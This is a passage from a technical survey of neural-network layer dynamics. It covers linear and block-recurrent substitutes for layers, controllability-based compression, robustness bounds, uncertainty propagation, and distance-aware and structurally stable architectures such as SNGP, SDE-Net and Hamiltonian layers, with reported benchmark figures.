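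| Model | Accuracy with 231 functions | Accuracy with 1,771 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 93.96% | 95.89% |
| Distillation | 95.98% | 96.77% |
| Original network | 95.88% | 95.88% |

The distilled model with 1,771 functions is more accurate than the network it imitates, so the two must give different answers on at least 0.89% of the test images. The figure could be as high as 7.35% if they make their mistakes on different images. The distilled model is therefore a better classifier but a doubtful stand-in for studying the original network, because test accuracy does not measure how closely one model matches another. When the original was ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, the distilled models were less accurate than the network, and a clear gap remained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

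The linear model isn't small either. The layers it replaces contain about 1,900 weights and shifts, while the matrices for ten classes have 2,310 and 17,710 entries. The dictionary also grows steeply with the width of the state. With 1,000 units instead of 20, it would contain about 500,000 products of up to two units.

### Do the lifted coordinates mean anything?

The eigenfunction $v + 1.82u^2$ above is meaningful in that it follows its own law. For a trained network, the coordinates are products of hidden units or of principal components, and each eigenfunction mixes hundreds of them. If nobody knows what units 3 and 17 respond to, their product is no easier to interpret. A different dictionary would also yield different coordinates for the same layer. Each eigenvalue has a corresponding mode, a direction in state space, and Aswani and colleagues leave open what their modes represent.

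*ReLaX* (2025) warns that dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) can produce spurious eigenvalues for complex systems. Eigenvalues also describe the effect of applying the same map repeatedly, so for a layer that runs once, singular values are a better measure of its sensitivity.

More data about a mode can at least show what it correlates with. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, found that the leading modes of language models differ reliably between exam subjects. They did not test whether altering the modes changes the answers, or compare the modes with something simpler, such as the average activation for each subject. Their measurements also show why a linear fit needs a baseline. One matrix predicted the next layer's state with a relative error of 0.190 on five subjects, but assuming that the state does not change gave an error of 0.245, so much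 of the apparent success came from the skip connections. A nonlinear lift made the prediction worse, with an error of at least 0.64.

*Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* (Aswani and Jabari, 2026) uses a neural network to learn the lift instead of choosing a dictionary by hand. This may improve the fit, but understanding the coordinates then requires interpreting another network.

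### Reusing a few nonlinear blocks

A substitute can be simpler without being linear. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) asked whether a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, could be reduced to two or three blocks applied repeatedly. They compared the activations of every pair of layers and grouped consecutive, similar layers into phases. They then trained one block per phase to reproduce the activations of every layer in that phase. Each step started from the substitute's own previous output, so errors could build up during training as they would in use.

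For DINOv2, a widely used model that turns images into general-purpose features, a replacement with two blocks kept 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and one with three blocks kept 98%, as measured by a linear classifier trained on the features. The replacement stores fewer weights but takes as long to run, because it applies its blocks as many times in total as the original has layers.

Matching the activations at every layer is stricter than matching only the final answers, which is what Kimura and Ohkubo's distillation does. Jacobs and colleagues also swapped layers within the original model. Accuracy held up when both layers came from the same phase but collapsed when they came from different phases, which supports the idea that the phases perform different operations. Because the substitute applies the same rule at every step within a phase, concepts such as equilibria are easier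 to apply to it than to an ordinary network.

The structure comes partly from training. Jacobs and colleagues trained smaller models on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. When they randomly skipped layers during training, the layers became more alike and the substitutes matched them better.

### Keeping the directions that matter

Control engineers simplify a large system by identifying which parts of its state an input can reach (controllability, or reachability) and which parts affect the output (observability). A part that lacks either property has no effect on the relation between input and output. The smallest system that preserves this relation is called a minimal realisation. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) applies this idea to the hidden layers of a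 classifier.

Reachability comes from the data. They run a sample of images through the network, record the state $h$ after a given layer and compute its covariance matrix $G_c$. Large eigenvalues belong to directions in which the state varies a lot from image to image. For observability, they compute the Jacobian $J$ of the output scores with respect to $h$ and average $J^\top J$ over images to get $G_o$. Its large eigenvalues belong to directions to which the scores are sensitive. The balanced test combines the two in

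$$B = G_c^{1/2}\,G_o\,G_c^{1/2}$$

and counts how many eigenvalues, starting from the largest, add up to 99.99% of the total.

A layer with three independent directions shows what the combination adds. Here $B$ is diagonal, and its entries are simply products:

| Direction | Variation over the data ($G_c$) | Effect on the output ($G_o$) | Product ($B$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
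| 2 | 0.000001 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The reachability test keeps directions 1 and 3, the observability test keeps 2 and 3, and the balanced test keeps only 3. The balanced test also doesn't depend on how neurons are scaled, because rescaling a neuron changes its entries in $G_c$ and $G_o$ by reciprocal factors.

Hamadouche and Hussain used the count in two ways on fully connected networks with four hidden layers. One was to keep the original weights and project each state onto the selected directions. The other was to train a new network from scratch, with exactly as many units in each layer as the count.

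| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original widths | 256, 256, 256, 256 | 2,048, 1,024, 1,024, 512 |
| Reachable directions | 251, 249, 250, 248 | 2,035, 769, 1,012, 503 |
| Observable directions | 218, 218, 215, 10 | 765, 923, 501, 10 |
| Balanced directions | 114, 90, 63, 10 | 410, 521, 398, 10 |
| Accuracy of the original | 96.60% | 54.45% |
| Accuracy of the projection | 96.00% | 53.71% |
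| Accuracy of the new network | 95.45% | 54.44% |
| Parameters, original and new | 400,906 and 106,323 | 9.97 million and 1.69 million |

The 10 in the last layer only reflects the number of classes, because ten scores that depend linearly on a state can depend on at most ten of its directions. On MNIST, the data reach almost every direction, but fewer than half of the first layer's directions affect the output enough to be needed.

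The new MNIST network has 73% fewer parameters and misclassifies 23 more of the 2,000 test images. The new CIFAR-10 network has 83% fewer parameters, runs about three times as fast and makes one more mistake in 10,000 images. The CIFAR-10 networks are poor classifiers even before the replacement because they ignore how the pixels are arranged. The projection saves no memory because it has to store the original weights as well as the selected directions.

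It is less clear whether the balanced test is responsible for the new network's performance. The new network takes only its layer widths from the test, and every network in the comparison with fewer units per layer uses these same widths. A network with four layers of 97 units would have about as many parameters as the new MNIST network and might do just as well. Cutting the original CIFAR-10 network down to the balanced widths and retraining it gave 55.22% accuracy, better than training from scratch, but the same procedure gave only 91.75% on MNIST.

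The new network has almost the same accuracy as the original on CIFAR-10, but it is a different function. Its cross-entropy loss on the test images was 1.52, compared with 1.74 for the original, so the two networks assign different probabilities.

For stable linear systems, the classical method of balanced truncation guarantees an error of at most twice the sum of the discarded Hankel singular values, which correspond to the square roots of the eigenvalues of $B$. Hamadouche and Hussain have no such bound for their nonlinear networks. State-space layers are an exception among modern architectures because the systems inside them are linear. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) applies balanced truncation to these linear systems but not to the nonlinear parts around them.

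### Does robustness survive the replacement?

The answer depends on which network goes into use. If the original stays in use and the substitute serves only to analyse it, a guarantee can carry over, provided that someone has bounded the error. Suppose every score of the substitute is within $\varepsilon$ of the original's throughout the region of interest. If the substitute has Lipschitz constant $L$ and its winning score leads by a margin $m$, the original's answer cannot change within a radius of

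$$\frac{m - 2\varepsilon}{2L}.$$

With $m = 3$ and $L = 3$, an error of 0.3 reduces the certified radius from 0.5 to 0.4, and an error of 1.5 reduces it to 0. The bound on $\varepsilon$ must hold for every input in the region, including any an attacker might construct. A least-squares fit controls only the average error on the data, and the accuracy figures above are also averages.

In the three-direction example, the data hardly vary along direction 2, so the balanced test discards it, even though the original network's output moves by 10 for each unit of change in that direction. If an attacker finds an image that shifts the state by 0.1 along direction 2, the original's output moves by 1 and the projection's does not move, so the projection would look robust to an attack that fools the original.

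If the substitute is used in place of the original layer, its own sensitivity matters, and this can be lower or higher than the original's. Removing a direction like number 2 may lower it. Replacing ReLU layers with polynomials may raise it, because the slope of $z^3$ is 3 at $z = 1$ but 300 at $z = 10$, whereas a ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant for all inputs. Neither Kimura and Ohkubo nor Hamadouche and Hussain tested their new models against attacks, so the effect on robustness is unknown.

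| Replacement | Match to the original | Main cost | What a bound on it says about the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise affine form | Exact, for one input at a time | A run of the original for each input | Limits the size of outputs; limits sensitivity only for ReLU-like functions |
| Koopman matrix | Approximate, best near the data used to fit it | A dictionary that grows steeply with width | Nothing without a worst-case error bound |
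| Balanced projection | Approximate, on directions that the data reach | Jacobians for many images | Nothing without a worst-case error bound |
| New network with balanced widths | Similar accuracy | The same Jacobians, then full training | Nothing, because it is a separate network |

A substitute can closely match a layer's outputs and still differ in its sensitivity to small changes in the input. For example, the functions $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but their largest slopes are 1 and 11. An analyst who wants the substitute to have the same sensitivity therefore has to compare sensitivities directly. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) did this by adding small vectors at each layer of GPT-2-large and checking that a 32-dimensional linear model predicted the shift in the output.

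## What can layer dynamics say about the uncertainty of a prediction?

A Lipschitz bound limits how much an output can change when the input changes, but a stable output can still be wrong. Judging whether to trust a prediction also requires an estimate of its uncertainty. This uncertainty has two sources, which Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) call aleatoric and epistemic in *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and would remain even if the model predicted the true probabilities. For example, a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7, and more training will not settle which. Noise in a camera or other sensor has a similar effect because it hides the true input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more data can reduce it.

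An ensemble, a group of networks trained from different starting weights, can separate the two. Suppose there are two classes, and two networks each assign a probability of 50% to each class. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.69, the same as the entropy of each network's own prediction, so both predictions indicate an ambiguous input. If one network instead gives 99% to the first class and the other gives 99% to the second, the average is still 50% each, but each network's own entropy is only 0.06. The remaining 0.64 measures their disagreement, a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

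### Insensitive and confidently wrong

A network's prediction can be insensitive to noise in the input and still have no basis in the training data. For example, a classifier with a single input $x$, trained on points near −1 for one class and near 1 for the other, might give the second class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-5x})$. At $x = 10$ this probability differs from 1 by about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ and its slope is about $10^{-21}$, so sensor noise would barely affect the prediction. But the training data contain no points near 10, so the classifier has no evidence about which class belongs there.

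*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the ordinary output layer, which computes confidence from the distance to the decision boundary, not the distance to the training data. An ensemble doesn't necessarily help, because several networks with slightly different slopes would all be certain at $x = 10$. Storm and colleagues' finding that exponents rise with ensemble entropy does not contradict this, because they measured it on test images of the same kind as the training images, where both quantities rise near class boundaries.

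Hidden layers can also discard the evidence that an input is unfamiliar. If a classifier needs only the first of two coordinates, it may map $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1000)$ to the same state, and no later layer can separate them. Researchers call this feature collapse.

Liu and colleagues prove that when a model has no evidence and the true answer may be anything, predicting equal probabilities for all classes minimises the worst-case loss. With ten classes, equal probabilities give a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ whatever the answer is. Putting 99% on one class and sharing the rest equally gives a loss of 6.8 if the answer is any other class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming any answer is possible is pessimistic. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise trucks but not pickup trucks, "truck" is a sensible guess for a pickup.

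### Pushing a cloud of inputs through the layers

Uncertainty from a noisy input is the easiest kind to calculate from the layers. Suppose the input is a known mean plus a random error $\delta_0$ with mean zero. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ has the variances of the components on its diagonal, and the other entries record how pairs of components vary together. To first order each layer multiplies the error by its Jacobian, so

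$$\Sigma_{k+1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_{k+1}\delta_{k+1}^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[J_k\delta_k\delta_k^\top J_k^\top\right] = J_k\,\Sigma_k\,J_k^\top.$$

The mean follows the ordinary forward pass, and the Jacobians come from the states along that pass.

If every input component has independent noise of variance $s^2$, the output covariance is $s^2JJ^\top$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the whole network. The standard deviation in the noisiest output direction is $s$ times the largest singular value of $J$, or $s\,e^{N\lambda}$ in terms of the finite-time Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. If the largest singular value is 16, input noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 produces output noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 in that direction. To this approximation, propagating input noise gives no information about the network beyond the singular values and directions of $J$.

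The extended Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object from noisy measurements, uses the same recursion. It propagates the covariance through a linearised model of the motion, adds a matrix $Q_k$ for errors in that model, and reduces the covariance when a measurement arrives. No measurements arrive between the layers of a network, so only the first two steps apply. *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Networks Using Extended Kalman Filtering* (Titensky, 2018) reports results comparable to those of existing methods with much less computation. The matrix $Q_k$ can represent the network's own errors, but the user has to choose it, because the recursion propagates this uncertainty and cannot estimate it.

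### What happens at a kink

The linear formula fails when the noise spreads across a bend in the activation function. If the input of a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, linearisation uses a slope of either 0 or 1, depending on the convention at the kink, and so gives an output variance of either 0 or $s^2$. The true value lies between them. The ReLU sets half the distribution to zero, so the mean of the squared output is $s^2/2$ and the mean output is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The variance is therefore

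$$s^2\left(\frac12 - \frac1{2\pi}\right) \approx 0.34\,s^2.$$

Linearisation also gets the mean wrong, giving 0 instead of $0.40s$. The error shrinks as the input's mean moves away from the kink:

| Mean of the input | Variance by linearisation | True variance |
|---|---|---|
| $-s$ | 0 | $0.07s^2$ |
| 0 | 0 or $s^2$ | $0.34s^2$ |
| $s$ | $s^2$ | $0.75s^2$ |
| $2s$ | $s^2$ | $0.96s^2$ |

Moment matching avoids this error. It treats the input of every activation function as normal, computes the mean and covariance of the outputs, and passes a normal distribution with those values to the next layer. For a ReLU whose input has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the mean output is

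$$m(\mu) = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/s) + s\,\phi(\mu/s),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(\mu/s)$ is the probability that the unit is on.

Covariances between units are harder, and earlier methods approximated or ignored them. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived an exact series. For two units $i$ and $j$ whose inputs have correlation $\rho$, the covariance of the outputs is

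$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\rho^k}{k!}\left(s_i^k\,\frac{\partial^k m_i}{\partial\mu_i^k}\right)\left(s_j^k\,\frac{\partial^k m_j}{\partial\mu_j^k}\right).$$

The derivative of $m$ is $\Phi(\mu/s)$, so the first term is the linear formula with each unit's slope replaced by its average slope. Taking both units to be the same unit gives its variance. For a ReLU whose input has mean zero, the first four terms are 0.25, 0.08, 0 and 0.007 times $s^2$, and their sum is close to the exact variance of $0.34s^2$.

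The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$ from the discussion of Lipschitz bounds shows why covariances matter. Its output variance is $s^2$, but a method that tracks only variances adds $0.34s^2$ for each unit and gets $0.68s^2$. It misses the remaining $0.32s^2$ because subtracting one unit from the other contributes minus twice their covariance, which is $-0.16s^2$. Adding variances also fails for a residual layer, because its input and update depend on each other. If $f(x) = -0.1x$, the variance of $x + f(x)$ is 0.81 times that of $x$, but adding the two variances gives a factor of 1.01. *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs* (2023) is motivated by skip connections like these and treats propagation as one optimization problem over the whole network.

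Wright and colleagues added random noise to MNIST images and compared the output variance from their formula with the variance across 75,000 sampled runs of a convolutional network. For the ten output scores, the sampled variance was on average 0.1% to 0.9% higher. With an older method that approximates the network by a piecewise linear function, the gap was 38% to 73%.

The remaining error comes from treating every state as normal. A unit's input is often close to normal because it is a sum over many units of the previous layer, but not always. For example, if $x$ has a standard normal distribution, two ReLU units can compute $-|x|$ as the input to a third. The third unit is never active, but it would be active 9% of the time if its input had a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

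Memory and computation limit the method more. A covariance matrix for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 23 billion entries, which take up 90 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Running the network on 200 noisy copies of the image estimates the variance of a roughly normal output to within about 10%, without such a matrix or any assumption about the hidden layers. Moment matching is therefore most attractive for small networks and for training, where sampling noise slows learning.

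Covariances can also represent lack of knowledge if the weights themselves are random. For a single connection with independent weight $w$ and input $x$, the variance of $wx$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[x^2]\,\mathrm{Var}(w),$$

and the second term remains when the input is exact. Training then has to learn a variance for each weight. Wright and colleagues did this for small networks on nine regression problems. Their exact covariances improved on an earlier approximation only slightly, and on two of the problems plain sampling did better than both. In these tests, the accuracy of propagation was probably not the main obstacle.

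### Sets instead of probabilities

If the noise has known limits but an unknown distribution, an analyst can propagate a set of possible states. The simplest set is a box, which consists of the range that bound propagation computes for each component at each layer. If one class's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the network is certain to predict that class for every input in the set. A box doesn't show which states are likely, so an extreme combination of errors counts as much as no error.

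Boxes grow too large because they do not record how components depend on each other. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1, one layer copies it into two units, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but a box allows each copy to take any value from 0 to 1 independently, so the computed output range is −1 to 1.

Splitting the input range restores some of the lost information. The box calculation gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5 both for $x$ between 0 and 0.5 and for $x$ between 0.5 and 1, so the combined range is half as wide as without splitting. Using ten pieces narrows it to −0.1 to 0.1.

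Splitting the input set evenly wastes computation on pieces that do not affect the final bound. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, first run random inputs through the network to find a region that the outputs certainly reach. A piece whose bound lies inside this region cannot enlarge the final bound, so it needs no further splitting. Their greedy algorithm repeatedly halves the piece whose bound extends farthest outside the region and stops when time runs out.

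The method can use boxes or a tighter enclosure such as CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines. This table shows by how much the estimated output area exceeded the true one, as a multiple of the true area, for random networks with two inputs and up to 100 bound calculations:

| Method | One hidden layer | Several hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, no splitting | 9.06 | 107,000 |
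| Boxes, greedy splitting | 1.44 | 19,300 |
| CROWN, no splitting | 1.55 | 574 |
| CROWN, greedy splitting | 0.07 | 0.17 |

In the deeper network, splitting alone is enough to make the bounds from CROWN useful, but not those from boxes, because boxes lose more information at every layer. The greedy splitting rule isn't always the best. For the small network with CROWN, an older rule gave tighter bounds when the goal was a box around the outputs or only their lower limits.

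The method is practical only when few inputs are uncertain. Dividing each of two inputs into ten parts gives 100 pieces, but dividing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image the same way would give $10^{784}$. Everett and colleagues therefore apply it to control problems. In a simulation where a robot had another robot's position only to within half a metre, the tighter bounds let it reach its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9, still without colliding.

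### Adding noise that grows away from the data

Neither covariances nor sets of inputs would warn us about the classifier at $x = 10$. For that, some part of the network has to respond to unfamiliar inputs. Kong, Sun and Zhang (2020), in *SDE-Net*, do this by adding noise to the layer dynamics. With step size $h$, their update is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,f(x_k) + \sqrt{h}\;g(x_0)\,Z_k,$$

where $Z_k$ is fresh standard normal noise at every step. The drift network $f$ does the usual work of a residual layer. The diffusion network $g$ sets the size of the noise. The factor $\sqrt h$ keeps the total noise independent of the number of steps, because variances of independent steps add up. This is the simplest numerical scheme for a stochastic differential equation, the noisy counterpart of Euler's method.

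The drift network learns to classify, while the diffusion network learns to give small values on training inputs and large values, up to a fixed maximum, on artificial outliers. These outliers are training inputs with strong random noise added. To simplify training, $g$ depends only on the state at the start of the noisy block, so the noise keeps the same size throughout the block. After training, the model runs ten times on each input. The average entropy of the ten predictions measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the final states measures epistemic uncertainty.

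Linearising the drift shows what that variance contains. If $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$, the covariance follows

$$\Sigma_{k+1} \approx (I + hJ_f)\,\Sigma_k\,(I + hJ_f)^\top + h\,g(x_0)^2 I,$$

which is the Kalman recursion with a learned $Q_k$. The drift stretches or shrinks the injected noise on its way to the output. Take $g = 1$ and a total time of 1. The final variance is 1 without drift, 0.43 with the contracting drift $-x$, and 3.19 with the expanding drift $x$. The supposed measure of lack of knowledge therefore also depends on the network's sensitivity, and a strongly contracting network could hide the warning.

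Kong and colleagues tested whether the model could distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The usual score for this, AUROC, is the probability that the model assigns higher uncertainty to a random unfamiliar input than to a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Single network | Ensemble of five | SDE-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | SVHN (house numbers) | 96.8% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
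| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 93.8% | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Songs and release years | Boston house prices | – | 59.8% | 84.4% |

These are large gains for a single model, which in the image tests had about half the parameters of one ordinary network. But SDE-Net, unlike the ensemble, was trained with artificial outliers. In the image tests, Kong and colleagues also ranked inputs by the probability of the predicted class, not by the variance of the final state, so these tests do not directly check their measure of epistemic uncertainty.

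SDE-Net's advantage was smaller for detecting mistakes on familiar data. It scored 96.8% on MNIST, compared with 97.5% for the ensemble, and 92.3% on SVHN, compared with 91.0%. When a repeated gradient attack altered SVHN images, every method except the ensemble quickly became overconfident. The diffusion network learns to recognise inputs that resemble the artificial outliers it was trained on, and adversarial images may not resemble them.

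Dropout during inference also makes the state's path through the layers random. But it switches off units at a fixed rate, so nothing in the method makes the noise larger for unfamiliar inputs.

### Keeping distances through the layers

Another approach is to measure how far an input is from the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues tested more widely two years later. SNGP limits the spectral norms of a residual network's hidden layers so that they preserve distances between inputs, and it replaces the output layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training states.

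The argument for the hidden layers uses the triangle inequality. If the update $f$ of a residual layer has Lipschitz constant $c < 1$, then for any two states $x$ and $y$

$$(1-c)\,\|x-y\| \;\le\; \|x + f(x) - y - f(y)\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-y\|.$$

The upper limit keeps small changes in the layer's input from causing large changes in its output. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, in which different inputs reach the same state.

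The limits multiply from block to block. With $c = 0.9$ and ten blocks, the final distance can be anywhere from $10^{-10}$ to about 613 times the original. An input at distance 1,000 from every training example could end up within a ten-millionth of one, where the output layer would treat it like a training example. Keeping the final distance between half and twice the original would require $c$ below about 0.067 for ten blocks, so each layer could change its input only slightly.

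Liu and colleagues did not keep $c$ below 1 in their image experiments, because a strict cap reduced accuracy. They capped the norms of a 28-layer classifier at 6 instead, which removes the lower limit because $1 - 6$ is negative. The theorem also does not cover layers that reduce the dimension of the state, which image classifiers have. It therefore motivates the method for these networks but provides no guarantee.

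The output layer is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts by comparing a new input with known examples. The similarity between two states at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2}$. With a single noise-free training example, the variance of the prediction is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0 at the example, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. SNGP approximates this model with about a thousand fixed random cosine functions, so one forward pass is enough. It then divides each score by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance. With two classes, a score of 4 normally gives a probability of 98%, which falls to 79% if $v = 20$.

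Even perfect preservation of the distances between inputs would be of limited use if those distances poorly reflected differences in meaning. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many pixel values but not its content, while adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) makes the same point about high-dimensional inputs, but adds that training encourages the network to find features in which distance is more meaningful.

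### How the methods compare with ensembles

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on a set of images and gets 80% of them right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Liu and colleagues measured this error on CIFAR-100 test images and on artificially corrupted versions of them, and used SVHN as the unfamiliar data. They also tested each half of SNGP separately.

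| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error, corrupted images | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.4% | 10.7 | 25.8 | 79.9% |
| Norm limits only | 80.5% | 11.1 | 26.8 | 79.8% |
| Gaussian process only | 80.3% | 3.4 | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| SNGP | 80.3% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 84.6% |
| Ensemble of ten | 82.5% | 4.1 | 14.6 | 81.2% |

SNGP was better calibrated than an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, though less accurate. Nearly all of its advantage came from the output layer. The norm limits, which are the part of SNGP that concerns layer dynamics, had no effect on their own and little effect in combination. On CIFAR-10, however, the ensemble had a lower calibration error than SNGP (1.1 against 1.7), while on ImageNet SNGP had the lower error (1.3 against 1.7).

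Part of the calibration gain may come from tuning the variance rather than from distance. Liu and colleagues fit the overall size of the variance on held-out data, which they note works much like temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all scores by one fitted number. An ordinary network with temperature scaling would have been a fairer comparison.

The norm limits mattered more outside image classification. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an older transformer, to sort chatbot requests into 150 types and to detect requests of no known type. With the Gaussian process alone, it reached an AUROC of 94.1%, but its calibration error was 7.5, worse than the ordinary network's 2.4. Adding the norm limits raised the AUROC to 96.9% and cut the calibration error to 1.4, about level with the ensemble's 96.4% and 1.3. Liu and colleagues recommend a cap just below 1 for a transformer's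 dense layers, which is much closer to what the theorem requires than the cap of 6 in the image network. These results fit the theory, but they come from one dataset, and the attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant.

Recent sources disagree about SNGP. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as matching an ensemble's calibration and its detection of unfamiliar inputs at close to the cost of one forward pass. Hofman and colleagues, who ran 23 methods under a common protocol, found that it detected unfamiliar inputs less well than an ordinary network. These are some of their AUROC scores, with unfamiliar images either similar to the training images or very different from them:

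| Method | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, different | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| SNGP | 84.7% | 88.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| DDU | 89.9% | 93.5% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Dropout during inference | 83.8% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 87.4% | 91.9% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Ensemble | 90.1% | 92.8% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
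| Credal wrapper | 91.8% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 82.8% |

DDU also limits the norms of the hidden layers, but it measures how densely the training states surround a new one. It beat the ensemble on very different images with CIFAR-10 and fell far below the ordinary network on similar images with ImageNet. The credal wrapper, which turns an ensemble's predictions into a range of probabilities for each class, did best in all four columns of this table. SDE-Net is not among the 23 methods, so there are no results here to compare with its 2020 ones.

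The benchmark is only partial evidence against SNGP. Hofman and colleagues started their ImageNet networks from published weights and trained them for only 20 more passes through the data, which may put SNGP at a disadvantage because it restricts the weights. In a separate test on recognising letters from numerical features, SNGP averaged 29% accuracy, while an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 93%. A gap that large suggests unsuitable settings rather than poor uncertainty estimates. On CIFAR-10, however, Hofman and colleagues trained the networks from scratch, and SNGP still performed worse.

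The summary results also leave out calibration error, so they don't test the strongest of Liu and colleagues' claims. They include selective prediction, in which a model can withhold a prediction when its uncertainty is high. On ImageNet, accuracy averaged over all rates of withholding was 93.5% for the ensemble, 92.7% for the ordinary network and 89.2% for SNGP.

Many different sets of hidden weights can fit the same training data, but they may give different predictions for a new input. An ensemble can capture these differences, which is hard for any single network to do. SNGP cannot capture them because it has only one set of hidden layers, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* also notes. The two approaches can be combined, but this takes as much computation as a full ensemble. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, an ensemble of ten SNGP models kept the ordinary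 ensemble's accuracy of 82.5% and cut its calibration error on corrupted images from 14.6 to 6.4.

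## Can a network be made stable by the way it is built?

SNGP limits how far each residual layer can move its input, but in the image networks the limit was too loose to guarantee anything. A stricter approach is to use a type of layer that is stable whatever its weights are. Training can then change the weights freely, and there is no need to compute a Lipschitz bound for the finished network.

### Rotating the state

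Haber and Ruthotto, who preferred networks that rotate their input, proposed layers of the form

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,\sigma\big((K-K^\top)x_k + b\big).$$

The matrix $K-K^\top$ is antisymmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign, so its eigenvalues are all imaginary or zero. Without the activation function, the differential equation $dx/dt = (K-K^\top)x$ therefore only rotates the state and preserves the distance between any two states.

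Euler's method loses this property, as it did for the oscillator in the first section. For a rotation with frequency 1 and steps of $h = 0.1$, distances grow by about 64% over 100 layers. With half the step size and twice as many layers, they still grow by 28%. Subtracting a small damping term, $0.05x$, from the velocity removes nearly all the growth at $h = 0.1$, but the continuous system is then no longer a pure rotation.

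The activation function causes a bigger problem, because antisymmetric weights control the eigenvalues but do not bound the Lipschitz constant. Suppose $K-K^\top$ has rows $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the activation is a ReLU with no shift. For a state $(u, v)$ with positive coordinates, the first unit is on and the second is off, so each layer adds $hv$ to $u$ and leaves $v$ unchanged. With $h = 0.1$, the states $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ reach $(11, 1)$ and $(21, 2)$ after 100 layers, about ten times as far apart as they began. The network still passes Haber and Ruthotto's stability test, because every eigenvalue of the layer's Jacobian is 1 here.

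### Conserving energy

Hamiltonian layers deal with the discretisation error by using a better numerical method. A Hamiltonian system, such as a set of planets or frictionless springs, has positions $q$ and momenta $p$ and conserves its energy. Ehrhardt and colleagues build a layer from such a system by splitting the state into two halves:

$$\hat q = q + h\,B^\top\sigma(Bp + b), \qquad \hat p = p - h\,C^\top\sigma(C\hat q + c).$$

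The second update uses the new position $\hat q$ where Euler's method would use the old one. This is the symplectic Euler method. For the rotation above, it conserves $q^2 + p^2 + hqp$ exactly, so at $h = 0.1$ distances change by at most about 5%, however many layers the network has.

The Jacobian of any such layer is symplectic, so its singular values come in pairs $s$ and $1/s$. The largest is therefore at least 1, and the gradient cannot vanish in every direction at once. On the small two-class problem from the first section, Ehrhardt and colleagues' 12-layer Hamiltonian network and the ordinary residual network both reached perfect accuracy, so the test shows no advantage over skip connections alone.

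A symplectic layer that shrinks one direction has to stretch another by the same factor, which is a drawback for robustness. For example, the map $(q, p) \mapsto (10q, 0.1p)$ is symplectic and multiplies changes in $q$ by 10.

### Settling into an equilibrium

Ciccone, Gallieri and colleagues (2018), in *NAIS-Net*, used the other classical notion of stability. Their blocks apply the same weights at every layer and feed the block's input $u$ into each one:

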